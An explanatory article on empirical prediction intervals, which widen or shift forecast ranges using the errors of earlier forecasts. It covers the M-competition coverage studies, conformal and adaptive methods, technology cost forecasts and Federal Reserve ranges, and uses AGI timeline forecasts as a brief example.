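# Empirical Prediction Intervals: Widening Forecasts by Their Past Errors, with AI Timelines as a Test Case

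## Forecast ranges and past errors

An empirical prediction interval is a range around a forecast whose width is based on the errors of earlier forecasts, rather than on the forecaster's confidence or an error estimate calculated from a statistical model. Forecasters have built such intervals for business telephone lines and exchange rates. Planners of large projects do something similar when they add a percentage to a cost estimate because earlier projects of the same kind went over budget. The idea also applies to forecasts of when an event will happen, including the disputed date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people.

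A *point forecast* is a single number, such as next year's sales or the year in which a bridge will open. The *horizon* is how far into the future the forecast extends. The *forecast error* is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error in a forecast date means that the event happened later than forecast. Some authors subtract the other way round, which flips every sign.

A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. In the review *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) prefers this term to "confidence interval", which statisticians usually reserve for estimates of a fixed but unknown quantity. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. If a forecaster issues a hundred 80% intervals and 60 of them contain the outcome, coverage is 60%, and the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place.

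### Late on average, and erratic

A commuter texts home each evening with the time she expects to arrive. Over ten evenings, her errors in minutes are, in order, −10, −5, 0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, where a negative number means she arrived early and a positive number means she arrived late.

On average, she arrives 10 minutes later than the time she texted, and this average error is her *bias*. Her errors also vary a good deal, and this variation is their *scatter*, which statisticians often measure by the standard deviation (about 12 minutes in her case). Either can occur without the other. Someone who always arrives exactly ten minutes after the texted time has a bias but no scatter, and the family can correct for it by adding ten minutes. No such adjustment will help with someone who is 20 minutes early as often as 20 minutes late, because those errors have scatter but no bias.

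*Quantiles* describe the scatter in more detail. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. One of the commuter's ten errors is below −5 minutes and one is above 25 minutes, so the middle 80% of her errors lie between those two values.

Now suppose she texts "18:30, give or take five minutes" and means this as an 80% range. The table shows how that range and three corrected ones would have done on the ten evenings.

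| Range for a text of 18:30 | Correction | Evenings inside, of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 18:25 to 18:35 | none | 3 |
| 18:35 to 18:45 | shifted by the bias | 4 |
| 18:15 to 18:45 | widened for the scatter | 7 |
| 18:25 to 18:55 | shifted and widened | 8 |

Shifting alone barely helps her, because her range was far too narrow. For a commuter whose travel times varied less, shifting would help a lot and widening would add little. The eight out of ten in the last row slightly overstates how well the corrected range works, because the corrections came from the same ten evenings. The eleventh evening would be a fairer test. Much of the trouble with published forecast ranges comes from not testing them on new data.

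### How far stated ranges fall short

The range that a forecaster or a model gives is its *stated uncertainty*. For statistical models it usually comes from a formula, which Chatfield writes in this general form:

point forecast ± z × √Var(e)

Here e is the forecast error at the given horizon, Var(e) is its variance (the square of the standard deviation), and z is a multiplier from the normal curve (1.96 for a 95% interval). The range is symmetric around the point forecast, so using it assumes that the bias is zero. To get the variance, the analyst fits a model to past data, assumes the model is true, and calculates how large its errors would then be.

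The M-competition, a forecasting contest that Spyros Makridakis organised, let researchers check such ranges on many series at once. Its results came out in 1982. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) says the contest compared 21 methods that extrapolate a series from its own past, generally on 1,001 economic time series. The organisers held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly series and the last 18 of each monthly series. They fitted each method to the remaining values and then forecast the ones they had held back.

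Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues returned to the 1,001 series in *Confidence intervals* (1987) to examine the forecast intervals. In the data used to fit the models, about as many observations fell outside the intervals as theory predicts, but in the held-back data far more did for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, measured the shortfall on the same series. He used exponential smoothing, which weights recent observations most heavily, and set the ranges by the normal curve. His 95% intervals contained 78.2% of the held-back outcomes, and his 90% intervals contained 72.7%. Coverage of the 95% intervals was 86.2% one step ahead and 74.4% eighteen steps ahead. In a subsample of 111 series, coverage was lowest for those with fewer than 20 observations to fit, at 57.3%. Lusk and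 Belhadjali, who co-wrote the 1987 study, had found about 80% coverage on the same 111 series with a different family of models, so the problem does not seem limited to Gardner's method.

Gardner also tried a cruder multiplier, based on Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, at most 1/k² of outcomes lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. A 95% interval therefore uses k = 4.47 instead of 1.96, which makes it well over twice as wide. Coverage on the 1,001 series rose to 96.4%. The inequality doesn't explain why forecasts go wrong, and Gardner acknowledges that the method might fail on other data, but the result gives a sense of how much too narrow the earlier intervals were.

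Later software did not by itself eliminate this shortfall in coverage. In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) ran two standard automatic procedures on the data from the first and third competitions. Coverage of the 95% intervals was as low as 76.8% and never more than 95%. A newer method averaged 94.5%. It combines the intervals of several models, using weights its designers chose partly for the coverage they give.

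### Why the ranges are too narrow

In the 1987 study, coverage was good on the fitted data and poor on the rest, probably in large part because an analyst chooses a model's parameters to fit the data in hand as closely as possible. The remaining gaps between the model and those data, the *residuals*, therefore tend to be smaller than the errors on new data. The effect is stronger when the analyst has also tried several kinds of model and kept the best-fitting one, since some of that good fit will be luck. Chatfield cites a demonstration with neural networks on a well-known set of airline data, in which the standard deviation of the errors on new data was typically about twice that on the fitted data. The ratio was even larger for the more complicated networks, which fitted better.

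A formula that assumes the model is correct also leaves out the model's own mistakes. *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) shows this with a simple case. Suppose Y = μ + u, where μ is a fixed mean and u is random noise. A forecaster who knew μ would make errors equal to u. If the forecasts are instead μ + b, where b is a mistake that varies from one forecast to the next, the error is u − b. The average error, or bias, is then minus the average of b, and the variance of the error is larger than that of u.

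A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the forecaster's mistakes have a standard deviation of 4, independent of the noise and zero on average. The errors then have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. A 95% interval that counts only the noise extends 1.96 × 3, or about 5.9, to either side of the forecast and contains about 76% of outcomes. If the forecasts are also 4 too high on average, it contains about 62%.

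Chatfield lists five reasons why intervals come out too narrow in practice, and not all of them need apply in any one case:

- The errors may not follow the normal curve. They may be lopsided, or extreme values may turn up more often than the curve allows, and mistakes in the data can distort the picture further.
- A forecast that depends on other variables may need forecasts of those variables too.
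- The analyst may have picked the wrong model.
- Even with the right model, the analyst has to estimate its parameters.
- The process behind the data may change, either during the period of the fit or afterwards.

These sources of error differ a lot in size. Estimating parameters usually matters least, because its effect shrinks in proportion to the number of observations, though Chatfield thinks it could matter for samples smaller than about 50. Choosing the wrong model is worse, and Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos call the neglect of model uncertainty probably the biggest factor. Free Range Statistics' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) reports a simulation that supports them, using artificial series for which the author knew the correct form of the model. When he gave the software that form in advance, coverage was only just below the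 nominal level. The formulas therefore work roughly as they should when their assumptions hold, but real forecasters are never given the right model.

Chatfield's most telling example is the statistician David Draper's study of oil price forecasts. Draper compared the 1990 forecasts of ten econometric models that had been proposed for predicting the price from data up to 1980. The forecasts often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total variance was uncertainty about the future *given* the chosen model, the only part analysts normally count. Because an interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, an interval based on that 20% is less than half as wide as it should be.

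A change in the process itself is harder to deal with. Chatfield mentions the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war, which abruptly altered many economic series. He thinks no method of computing forecasts or intervals is likely to succeed after such a break. That applies to intervals built from past errors too.

People who set ranges by judgement rather than by formula also tend to make them too narrow. Chatfield quotes a 1996 summary in which the evidence on their accuracy and calibration is "not very encouraging".

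In 1971 the statisticians Williams and Goodman proposed basing forecast ranges on past errors instead of theory. The analyst goes back through a series, makes a forecast at each point from the data available up to then, and compares it with what happened. The analyst then uses the collected errors to set the range around the next forecast.

Past forecast errors already include the combined effects of wrong models, badly estimated parameters and lopsided noise, so the analyst does not have to separate them. It also does not matter how the forecasts were made. Lee and Scholtes note that the approach extends to forecasts that rest partly on human judgement, for which no formula exists.

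### Forecasts of an AGI date

Forecasts of AGI rest largely on judgement, sometimes with a model behind it, and the careful ones give a probability distribution over years. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is one version of AGI. On the assumption that this happens within the century, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065, so 2039 to 2065 is a 50% prediction interval. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had a median of 2047 on the same assumption. They put the probability that it happens within the century at about 80%, so their unconditional probability of seeing it by 2047 is nearer 40% than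 50%.

Other forecasters expect something similar far sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written in November for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35% to 65% probability that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Past errors could shift a distribution like the panel's or widen it. If AI milestones have tended to arrive before forecasters expected them, the average error is negative, and adding it moves all three dates (2039, 2050 and 2065) earlier. If the errors were large but went in both directions, correcting for them moves the 25% date earlier and the 75% date later, and leaves the median roughly where it was. Either correction makes AGI by 2030 more probable, but a shift lowers the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived by 2080, while widening raises it.

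It takes a record of many errors to tell whether an AGI forecast should be moved earlier or widened in both directions. Recent experience seems to favour moving it earlier. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters of the past 18 months expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. But a single miss could have either of two causes. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues published model-based distributions, and even the most aggressive of these gave less than a 4% probability to the speed-up of AI research that they now infer. That distribution could have been centred too late or been too narrow.

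## Turning a record of errors into a prediction interval

To build an empirical prediction interval, an analyst replays the past and collects the mistakes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Go back to an early date in the series and forecast each horizon of interest (one month ahead, two months ahead and so on) from the data available on that date.
2. Compare each forecast with what happened, and record the error under its horizon.
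3. Move forward one period and do the same again, until the data run out.
4. At each horizon, sort the errors and find the quantiles that match the desired coverage. For an 80% interval, these are the 10% and 90% quantiles.
5. Make a new forecast from today's data and add the two quantiles to it.

Step 1 is the easiest to get wrong, because information from later dates can slip in. An analyst who chooses a method after looking at the whole series, or uses figures that a statistics office has since revised, will tend to record smaller errors than a forecaster working at the time would have made. With human judgement the replay is impossible, since nobody can forget what happened next, so the errors have to come from forecasts that people recorded at the time.

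Lee and Scholtes put the last two steps into a formula. Let ŷ be the new forecast, c the desired coverage (0.8 for an 80% interval) and Q(p) the value below which a share p of the errors at that horizon lies. The interval then runs

from ŷ + Q((1 − c)/2) to ŷ + Q((1 + c)/2)

Nobody knows the true quantiles, so the analyst has to estimate them from the k past errors at hand. The normal-curve version uses the average m and the standard deviation s of those errors:

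ŷ + m ± z × s

For an 80% interval, z is 1.28. This formula is much like Chatfield's formula for stated uncertainty, but s measures the errors the method actually made at that horizon instead of those it would make if its model were true. Including m shifts the whole interval by the bias.

The rank-based version sorts the errors from e(1), the lowest, to e(k), the highest, and picks two of them:

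from ŷ + e(L) to ŷ + e(U), where L = ⌊k(1 − c)/2⌋ + 1 and U = ⌊k(1 + c)/2⌋ + 1

The half-brackets mean "round down". This version doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular curve, so the interval can extend further on one side of the forecast than on the other. It also includes the bias, unless the analyst chooses to subtract the average error before sorting.

### Nine errors and a forecast of 200

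Suppose a forecaster's nine past errors, as percentages of the forecast, were −12, −8, −5, −3, 0, 2, 4, 9 and 20. The new forecast is 200, and the forecaster wants an 80% interval. With k = 9 and c = 0.8, L is ⌊0.9⌋ + 1 = 1 and U is ⌊8.1⌋ + 1 = 9, so the limits are the lowest and highest errors, −12% and 20%. Applied to the forecast of 200, they give an interval from 176 to 240.

The nine errors have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 9.1, so the normal-curve version gives different limits, 0.8 ± 1.28 × 9.1.

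Another version ignores the sign of the errors. It belongs to *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that put a range around any forecast by ranking past errors. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) describes the basic recipe. The analyst sorts the n errors by absolute size, from smallest to largest, and takes the one whose rank is c × (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the eighth of nine, which is 12.

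| Method | Limits, % of forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks, with signs | −12 to +20 | 176 to 240 |
| Normal curve | −10.8 to +12.4 | 178 to 225 |
| Ranks, without signs | −12 to +12 | 176 to 224 |

The methods give nearly the same lower limit, but their upper limits differ by about 15, entirely because of the single error of +20. Nine errors are too few to show whether that one was a fluke or a sign that large overshoots are fairly common. The usual small-sample correction to the normal-curve version replaces z with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution and allows for uncertainty in the average. This widens that version's interval to 173 to 230.

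### How many errors an interval needs

The 80% in the rank-based intervals comes from a counting argument. Suppose the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The next error, the tenth, is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has a one in ten chance of being the lowest and a one in ten chance of being the highest, which leaves an 80% chance that it falls between the lowest and highest of the first nine.

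With n past errors, the probability that the next one falls within their range is therefore (n − 1)/(n + 1). Nine errors give 80%, nineteen give 90% and thirty-nine give 95%. A 98% interval requires 99 errors, or about a century of yearly forecasts made one year ahead. Even then, the limits are just the lowest and highest errors on record, and the rule doesn't show how far outside them the remaining 2% of outcomes might fall.

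With more errors than the minimum, the analyst can set the interval's limits inside the extremes. The next error falls between the i-th and j-th of n ranked errors with probability (j − i)/(n + 1), so with 99 errors an 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th. Its limits are much more stable than those from nine errors, because no single extreme error can move them far.

The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) calls the result exact for samples of any size and stresses that the probability is an average over all the samples that could have arisen.

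An interval built from any one set of errors may have higher or lower coverage than that average. For n independent errors and a target coverage of c, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true coverage as c(1 − c)/(n + 2). With nine errors and an 80% target, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points, and the true coverage has roughly a 7% chance of being below 60%. With 99 errors, the standard deviation falls to 4 points. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 past errors for most purposes, which reduces the standard deviation to just over 1 point.

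Lee and Scholtes's rank formula returns a finite interval even when the record is too short for the requested coverage. If the forecaster with nine errors wants a 95% interval, L and U are still 1 and 9, and the formula returns 176 to 240 again, although the coverage is still only 80%. Conformal methods avoid this by adding one imaginary error of infinite size to the list, as Wang and Girolimetto (2026) explain in *conformalForecast*, their description of a software package for such intervals. When the record is too short, the limit then becomes infinite, which is correct but no use for planning.

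Errors from a time series are rarely exactly exchangeable. A forecaster who was too low last month is often too low again this month, and the typical size of the errors may change over the years. The counting rule is therefore only approximate, but it still shows when a record is far too short.

### Choosing the scale of the errors

Adding old errors to a new forecast makes sense only if the two are on a comparable scale. The simplest choice is to measure errors in the units of the series. This suits quantities whose errors do not grow with their level, and it is the only one of the three common options that works when values can be zero or negative. Wang and Girolimetto tested their package on New South Wales electricity prices that ranged from −20 to 204 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, for which percentage errors would have been meaningless.

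For sales or costs, a miss of 10 units usually matters more when the level is 50 than when it is 500, and percentage errors account for this. The error has to be a percentage of the forecast, because the outcome is still unknown when the forecaster sets the interval. Some published accuracy figures divide by the outcome instead. If the forecast was 80 and the outcome 100, the error is 20% of the outcome but 25% of the forecast, so confusing the two gives the wrong limits.

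A logarithmic error is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the outcome to the forecast. Misses by the same factor in either direction have errors of the same size. An outcome of twice the forecast has an error of +0.69, and an outcome of half the forecast has an error of −0.69. As percentages of the forecast, these errors are +100% and −50%.

Suppose every outcome is either double the forecast or half of it, with equal frequency. In percentages, the average error is +25 and the standard deviation is 75, so a normal-curve 95% interval runs from 122% below the forecast to 172% above it. The lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a cost or a population. In natural logarithms, the average error is zero and the standard deviation is 0.69, so the 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the forecast to almost four times the forecast.

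Logarithms suit quantities that grow by multiplication because errors add up on a logarithmic scale. Two successive surprises that each raise sales by 10% raise them by 21% in total, not 20%. On the logarithmic scale, each surprise is about 0.095 and the total is exactly twice that. Sums of many small independent surprises also tend towards the normal curve, so the normal-curve formula is more plausible on this scale than on the original one.

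The rank-based interval with signs is the same whether errors are expressed as percentages or logarithms. Taking logarithms does not change the order of the errors, so the same past errors set the limits, and the nine errors above give 176 to 240 either way. The choice matters when the analyst averages the errors, fits a curve to them or ignores their signs, but it matters little if the errors are small. On the logarithmic scale, the normal-curve interval for the forecast of 200 is 179 to 225, almost the same as before.

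### Three ways of getting the quantiles

Williams and Goodman followed the five steps above, refitting their model each time they added an observation. On monthly numbers of business telephone lines, they found that the errors looked more like a gamma distribution, which is lopsided, than a normal curve. So they took their limits from the quantiles of the errors, with promising results. But Gardner wrote in 1988 that the procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have reported an application since.

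Gardner's own method saves work by fitting the model only once. The analyst runs the fitted model through the same data again, once for each horizon, and calculates the standard deviation of the errors at that horizon. The interval extends on each side of the forecast by that standard deviation times a multiplier from Chebyshev's inequality. On the subsample of 111 series from the M-competition, Gardner's 95% intervals contained 95.8% of the held-back outcomes, against 79.1% for intervals that used the same standard deviations with a multiplier from the normal curve. His 90% intervals contained 90.8%, against 72.9%.

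The Chebyshev interval's extra width helped with one quarterly series, whose trend changed sharply after the first 56 quarters, the period Gardner used to fit a model. All eight remaining values fell inside the Chebyshev interval, but only three fell inside the normal one.

These close matches were partly luck. Gardner's standard deviations were too small because they came from fitted data, while Chebyshev's multiplier is larger than most distributions require. The two errors roughly cancelled on the M-competition series, but not for series with fewer than 20 observations to fit, where the 95% intervals contained only 82.7% of outcomes. In a later review, Gardner (2006) reports Chatfield's objection that the intervals are sometimes too wide to be useful in practice. High coverage alone does not answer this objection, because it is easy to get by making the intervals wide enough.

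When an analyst estimates each horizon separately, chance can make the interval for five months ahead narrower than the one for four. To address this, Taylor and Bunn (1999), in *Quantile regression approach to generating prediction intervals*, fitted a smooth function that relates each quantile of the errors to the horizon. Ordinary regression finds the line that best follows the average of the data, whereas quantile regression finds the line below which a chosen share of the data lies. It does this by penalising misses on one side more heavily. For the 90% quantile, an error above the line counts nine times as much as an equally large one below it.

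Taylor and Bunn's method does not assume a normal curve or rely on Chebyshev's very wide bounds, and it uses errors from each horizon to help estimate the intervals at the others. In a review, Gardner calls the results excellent on both simulated series and M-competition data. But the method uses errors on the data the model was fitted to, so it does not capture the extra error that appears on new data.

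Faster computers have since removed the main objection to Williams and Goodman's approach. On a laptop, Wang and Girolimetto took about a tenth of a second to extend four sets of intervals with an hour of new electricity prices, and 39 seconds to recalculate everything from the start.

### When the forecasting model is wrong

Past errors are attractive because they should give the right width even for a poor model. Lee and Scholtes proved a version of this. If the process behind the data is stationary, meaning that its behaviour does not change over time, and one long stretch of it is representative of the whole, then the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the series gets longer, and coverage approaches the target even if the forecasting model is wrong. Yang, Tang and Yau (2024), in *Empirical prediction intervals for additive Holt–Winters methods under misspecification*, later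 proved a similar result for a class of procedures that includes the widely used Holt–Winters forecasts.

Lee and Scholtes's proof requires each forecast to use a window of fixed length, such as the latest 30 observations. Williams and Goodman's window grew at every step, so their later forecasts used more data and had less error from estimating the model. The early errors in such a record are therefore a little too large as a guide to the next one. This may not matter much in practice, because the error from estimating the model is usually small.

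A longer fixed window would improve the forecasts but leave fewer errors to estimate the quantiles from. For example, a series of 120 observations with a window of 30 yields 90 errors one step ahead and 81 errors ten steps ahead. Lee and Scholtes found that windows of 20 to 30 worked well for series of this length.

They then tested the method on artificial series of 120 observations generated from known processes. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and compared four kinds of 80% interval. The table gives the average coverage of three of them in six of the cases. It leaves out the fourth kind, whose limits come from past values of the series and not from the forecasts. In a *random walk*, each value equals the previous one plus noise, so the series has no normal level to return to.

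| Case | Steps ahead | Model's own formula | Past errors, normal curve | Past errors, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, normal noise | 1 | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| Right model, normal noise | 10 | 74% | 74% | 73% |
| Right model, lopsided noise | 1 | 89% | 87% | 78% |
| Forecasts off by a constant amount | 1 | 59% | 79% | 78% |
| Random-walk forecasts of a series that returns to its average | 10 | 92% | 77% | 76% |
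| The reverse: forecasts assume a return to the average, but the series is a random walk | 10 | 67% | 73% | 71% |

When the model is right and the noise is normal, intervals built from past errors are no better than those from the model's formula. They help most when the forecasts are biased, because the formula assumes zero bias. In the other cases where the model is wrong, their coverage is still closer to 80% than the formula's, though it falls short ten steps ahead. Using the ranks of the past errors works slightly worse than fitting a normal curve to them when the noise is normal, because estimating a quantile near the edge of a distribution takes more data than estimating a standard deviation. Ranks work much better when the noise is lopsided.

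It is also easy to choose the wrong model. When Lee and Scholtes used a standard statistical criterion to choose how many past values to include, they got the right number in 72% of trials for one process and 53% for another. In trials where the series did return to its average, a common test failed to rule out a random walk about 70% of the time.

Economists face this last problem with real exchange rates, which compare the price of a basket of goods in two countries. One school holds that these rates return to a long-run level, and another that they follow a random walk. Lee and Scholtes took monthly rates between the US dollar and nine other currencies, starting in 1974, and converted them to logarithms. They used a window of 120 months to set intervals for each of the next ten months, then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process, which gave 183 or 317 intervals per currency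 at each horizon. They did this with one model from each school.

Coverage of the empirical intervals changed little with the choice of model, while coverage of the formula-based intervals depended heavily on the model and varied a lot between countries. One month ahead, the two methods performed about equally. With the model that assumes a return to the average, the 80% intervals covered 76% to 83% of outcomes using the formula and 76% to 84% using the rank-based empirical method. The empirical intervals did better at longer horizons, where the two models imply very different amounts of uncertainty.

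From these tests, Lee and Scholtes conclude that forecasts up to ten steps ahead generally need a series of at least 120 observations. A series of 120 observations yields fewer than 120 errors, and those errors overlap. Two ten-month forecasts made a month apart share nine months of surprises, so if one is badly wrong, the other probably is too. The 81 ten-step errors from 120 months cover only nine separate ten-month stretches, so they contain far less information than 81 independent errors would.

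Intervals built from past errors sometimes beat a formula only slightly. Sabashvili compared eight methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead and a 90% target. Each interval's score was its width plus a penalty if the outcome fell outside it. At 90%, the penalty was 20 times the distance between the outcome and the interval. Plain quantiles of past errors, taken separately for each horizon, had the best score and met the coverage target. The model's own normal-curve formula came second and also met the target. Another procedure based on past forecast errors, from a popular software library, covered less than 90%, so the details of the calculation evidently matter.

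### The same width in calm and turbulent times

The main limitation Lee and Scholtes name is that the interval reflects how large errors have been in general and does not respond to present circumstances. Suppose a market is calm half the time and turbulent the other half, and forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods and 3 in turbulent ones. An 80% interval built from all the errors extends about 2.6 to either side of the forecast. It contains 80% of outcomes overall, but 99% in calm periods and 61% in turbulent ones, so a trader who can see that the market is turbulent should not rely on it.

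The US National Hurricane Center publishes an interval of this kind on its storm maps. Its "cone" is formed from circles around the forecast positions of a storm's centre at set times up to five days ahead. According to the center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, each circle is sized to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the past five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the errors of 2021 to 2025 give a radius of 25 nautical miles (46 km) at 12 hours and 200 nautical miles (370 km) at five days.

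Every Atlantic storm of the season gets circles of the same size, whether its path is easy or hard to predict. The circles also don't account for the direction of the errors. The National Hurricane Center (2026) announced an experimental cone that uses ellipses instead. The ellipses account separately for errors along the storm's path and errors to the side, and each should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time.

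Some newer methods let the width respond to recent misses. In *adaptive* conformal prediction, the forecaster adjusts the quantile after every outcome:

new tail probability = old tail probability + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell beyond that limit and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of the adjustment. In their test on electricity prices, Wang and Girolimetto used γ = 0.005 and a target of 5% in each tail. Each miss lowers the tail probability by 0.475 percentage points, which moves the limit outwards, and each hit raises it by 0.025 points. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nineteen hits.

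The prices came from five Australian regions in April 2026. The official forecasts were made 15 to 60 minutes ahead and had no intervals. Wang and Girolimetto compared five methods, each of which either used the latest 192 errors or adjusted its limits as new errors arrived. Overall coverage of the 90% intervals was between 87.5% and 90.8% in every region. In New South Wales, coverage within stretches of 100 forecasts fluctuated noticeably for all the methods, including the adaptive ones.

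Plain quantiles did worst in South Australia, where their coverage was 87.5%. Giving more weight to recent errors raised it to 89.8%. The adaptive method's coverage was within about 0.2 points of 90% in all five regions. But about ten misses in a row on the same side lower its tail probability so far that no recorded error is large enough to set the bound. The interval then becomes infinitely wide, which happened at least once in four of the five regions.

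## Longer horizons and changed conditions

The Australian electricity forecasts were an easy case for estimating uncertainty from past errors. They extended no more than an hour ahead, new outcomes kept arriving, and the next hour usually resembled the last few. Someone forecasting the price of solar panels 17 years from now has much less useful evidence. Few recorded forecasts extend that far ahead, conditions may have changed since forecasters made them, and many of the errors may come from the same few surprises.

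### How errors grow with the horizon

In a random walk, each year adds an independent surprise. If each surprise has standard deviation K, the variances add up to τK² after τ years, so the typical forecast error is K√τ. A forecast four years ahead is then off by about twice as much as a forecast one year ahead.

This assumes that the forecaster knows the trend. Usually the forecaster has to estimate it from some number m of past yearly changes. A mistake in the trend repeats itself every year, so its contribution to the error grows in proportion to τ, not √τ. Together, the two sources of error give

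variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The table shows the typical error at each horizon as a multiple of the typical error one year ahead.

| Years ahead | Trend known | Trend estimated from 33 changes | Trend estimated from 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 11.2 |

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the formula on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, solar panels and American milk. For each year in a technology's record, they estimated the trend in the logarithm of the cost from the five yearly changes up to that year, then forecast every later year in the record. This gave them 8,212 errors, 6,391 of them from forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

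The cost of DNA sequencing fluctuates far more than the price of milk, so the raw errors were not comparable. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the standard deviation of the five yearly changes behind the forecast and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the formula is right, the scaled errors for every technology and horizon should follow the same Student's t distribution, so an analyst can pool them.

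The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to surprises that carry over from one year to the next, so that an unusually fast fall in cost tends to be followed by another. They added a number for the strength of this carry-over, used the same value for all technologies, and chose 0.63 because it reproduced the errors. Estimates from the individual series average about 0.25, which fitted less well. They therefore tuned the formula to the errors it was meant to explain, although a single number had to fit 20 horizons at once.

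They had also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full record. One of these was nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which technologies would keep improving, so the pooled errors may understate the likely error for a technology whose progress could stall.

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when modules cost $0.82 per watt. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, with yearly deviations from that trend of about 15%. Their formula gives a median price for 2030 of about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% interval from about $0.02 to $1.13. It gives about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

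This wide range is for 17 years ahead, which is within the horizons Farmer and Lafond tested, but the amount of evidence falls quickly as the horizon grows. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one forecast 20 years ahead. Those nine produce 121 such forecasts, 54 of them about milk. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight did not change their results much, but reweighting does not make up for the shortage of long records.

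Many records contain only errors from one to three years ahead, and extrapolating from these to decades is much riskier. Three years ahead, the typical error is 1.7 times the one-year error if the forecaster knows the trend, and 2.0 times if the forecaster estimates it from five yearly changes. Thirty independent errors determine a standard deviation only to within about 13%, so a forecaster can't distinguish the two cases from a modest record. At 25 years, the interval is more than twice as wide if the trend is estimated as it is if the trend is known.

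Some forecast errors stop growing as the horizon lengthens. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) found that the typical error in US inflation forecasts levels off at about 1 percentage point beyond four quarters, and in growth forecasts at about 2 points. Errors in unemployment forecasts kept growing, to about 2 points almost four years ahead. An economy's growth rate tends to return to its average, which limits how wrong a sensible forecast can be. Scaling the errors of one-year growth forecasts by √τ would therefore produce intervals that are too wide. Because a 25-year interval based on short-horizon errors depends mostly on how the analyst assumes errors grow, it is worth calculating under more than one assumption.

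### Which twenty years to count

Reifschneider and Tulip's paper describes how the US Federal Reserve puts ranges around its economic forecasts. The committee that sets interest rates publishes its members' forecasts of growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. To estimate how wrong these forecasts might be, the Federal Reserve collects 20 years of forecasts from six sources: the committee, Federal Reserve staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the presidential administration and two surveys of outside forecasters.

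For each source and horizon, the Federal Reserve calculates the *root mean squared error*, which is the square root of the average squared error, and then averages the results across sources. The published range is the committee's median forecast plus or minus this figure. If the errors follow a normal curve and have no bias, about 68% of outcomes should fall inside the range, which the Federal Reserve rounds to 70%. A root mean squared error does not subtract the average error first, so past bias widens the range but does not shift its center.

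In its July *Monetary Policy Report*, the Federal Reserve (2026) gave a range of ±1.7 percentage points for growth in the current year. A committee member's forecast of 3% growth therefore becomes a range of 1.3% to 4.7%. For growth two years later, the range was ±2.2 points, or 0.8% to 5.2%.

These figures are based on forecast errors from 2006 to 2025, while Reifschneider and Tulip used errors from 1996 to 2015. The table compares the two periods, in percentage points, for forecasts made at about the same time of year. Each cell gives the earlier period first.

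| Forecast of | Same year | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.4 → 1.7 | 2.1 → 1.8 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Unemployment | 0.4 → 0.9 | 1.3 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.8 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Short-term interest rates | 0.7 → 0.7 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 2.2 → 2.3 |

Although the two periods share ten years, the range for same-year unemployment more than doubled and the range for next year's inflation grew by more than half. The later period includes the pandemic and the inflation that followed, which probably explains most of the increase.

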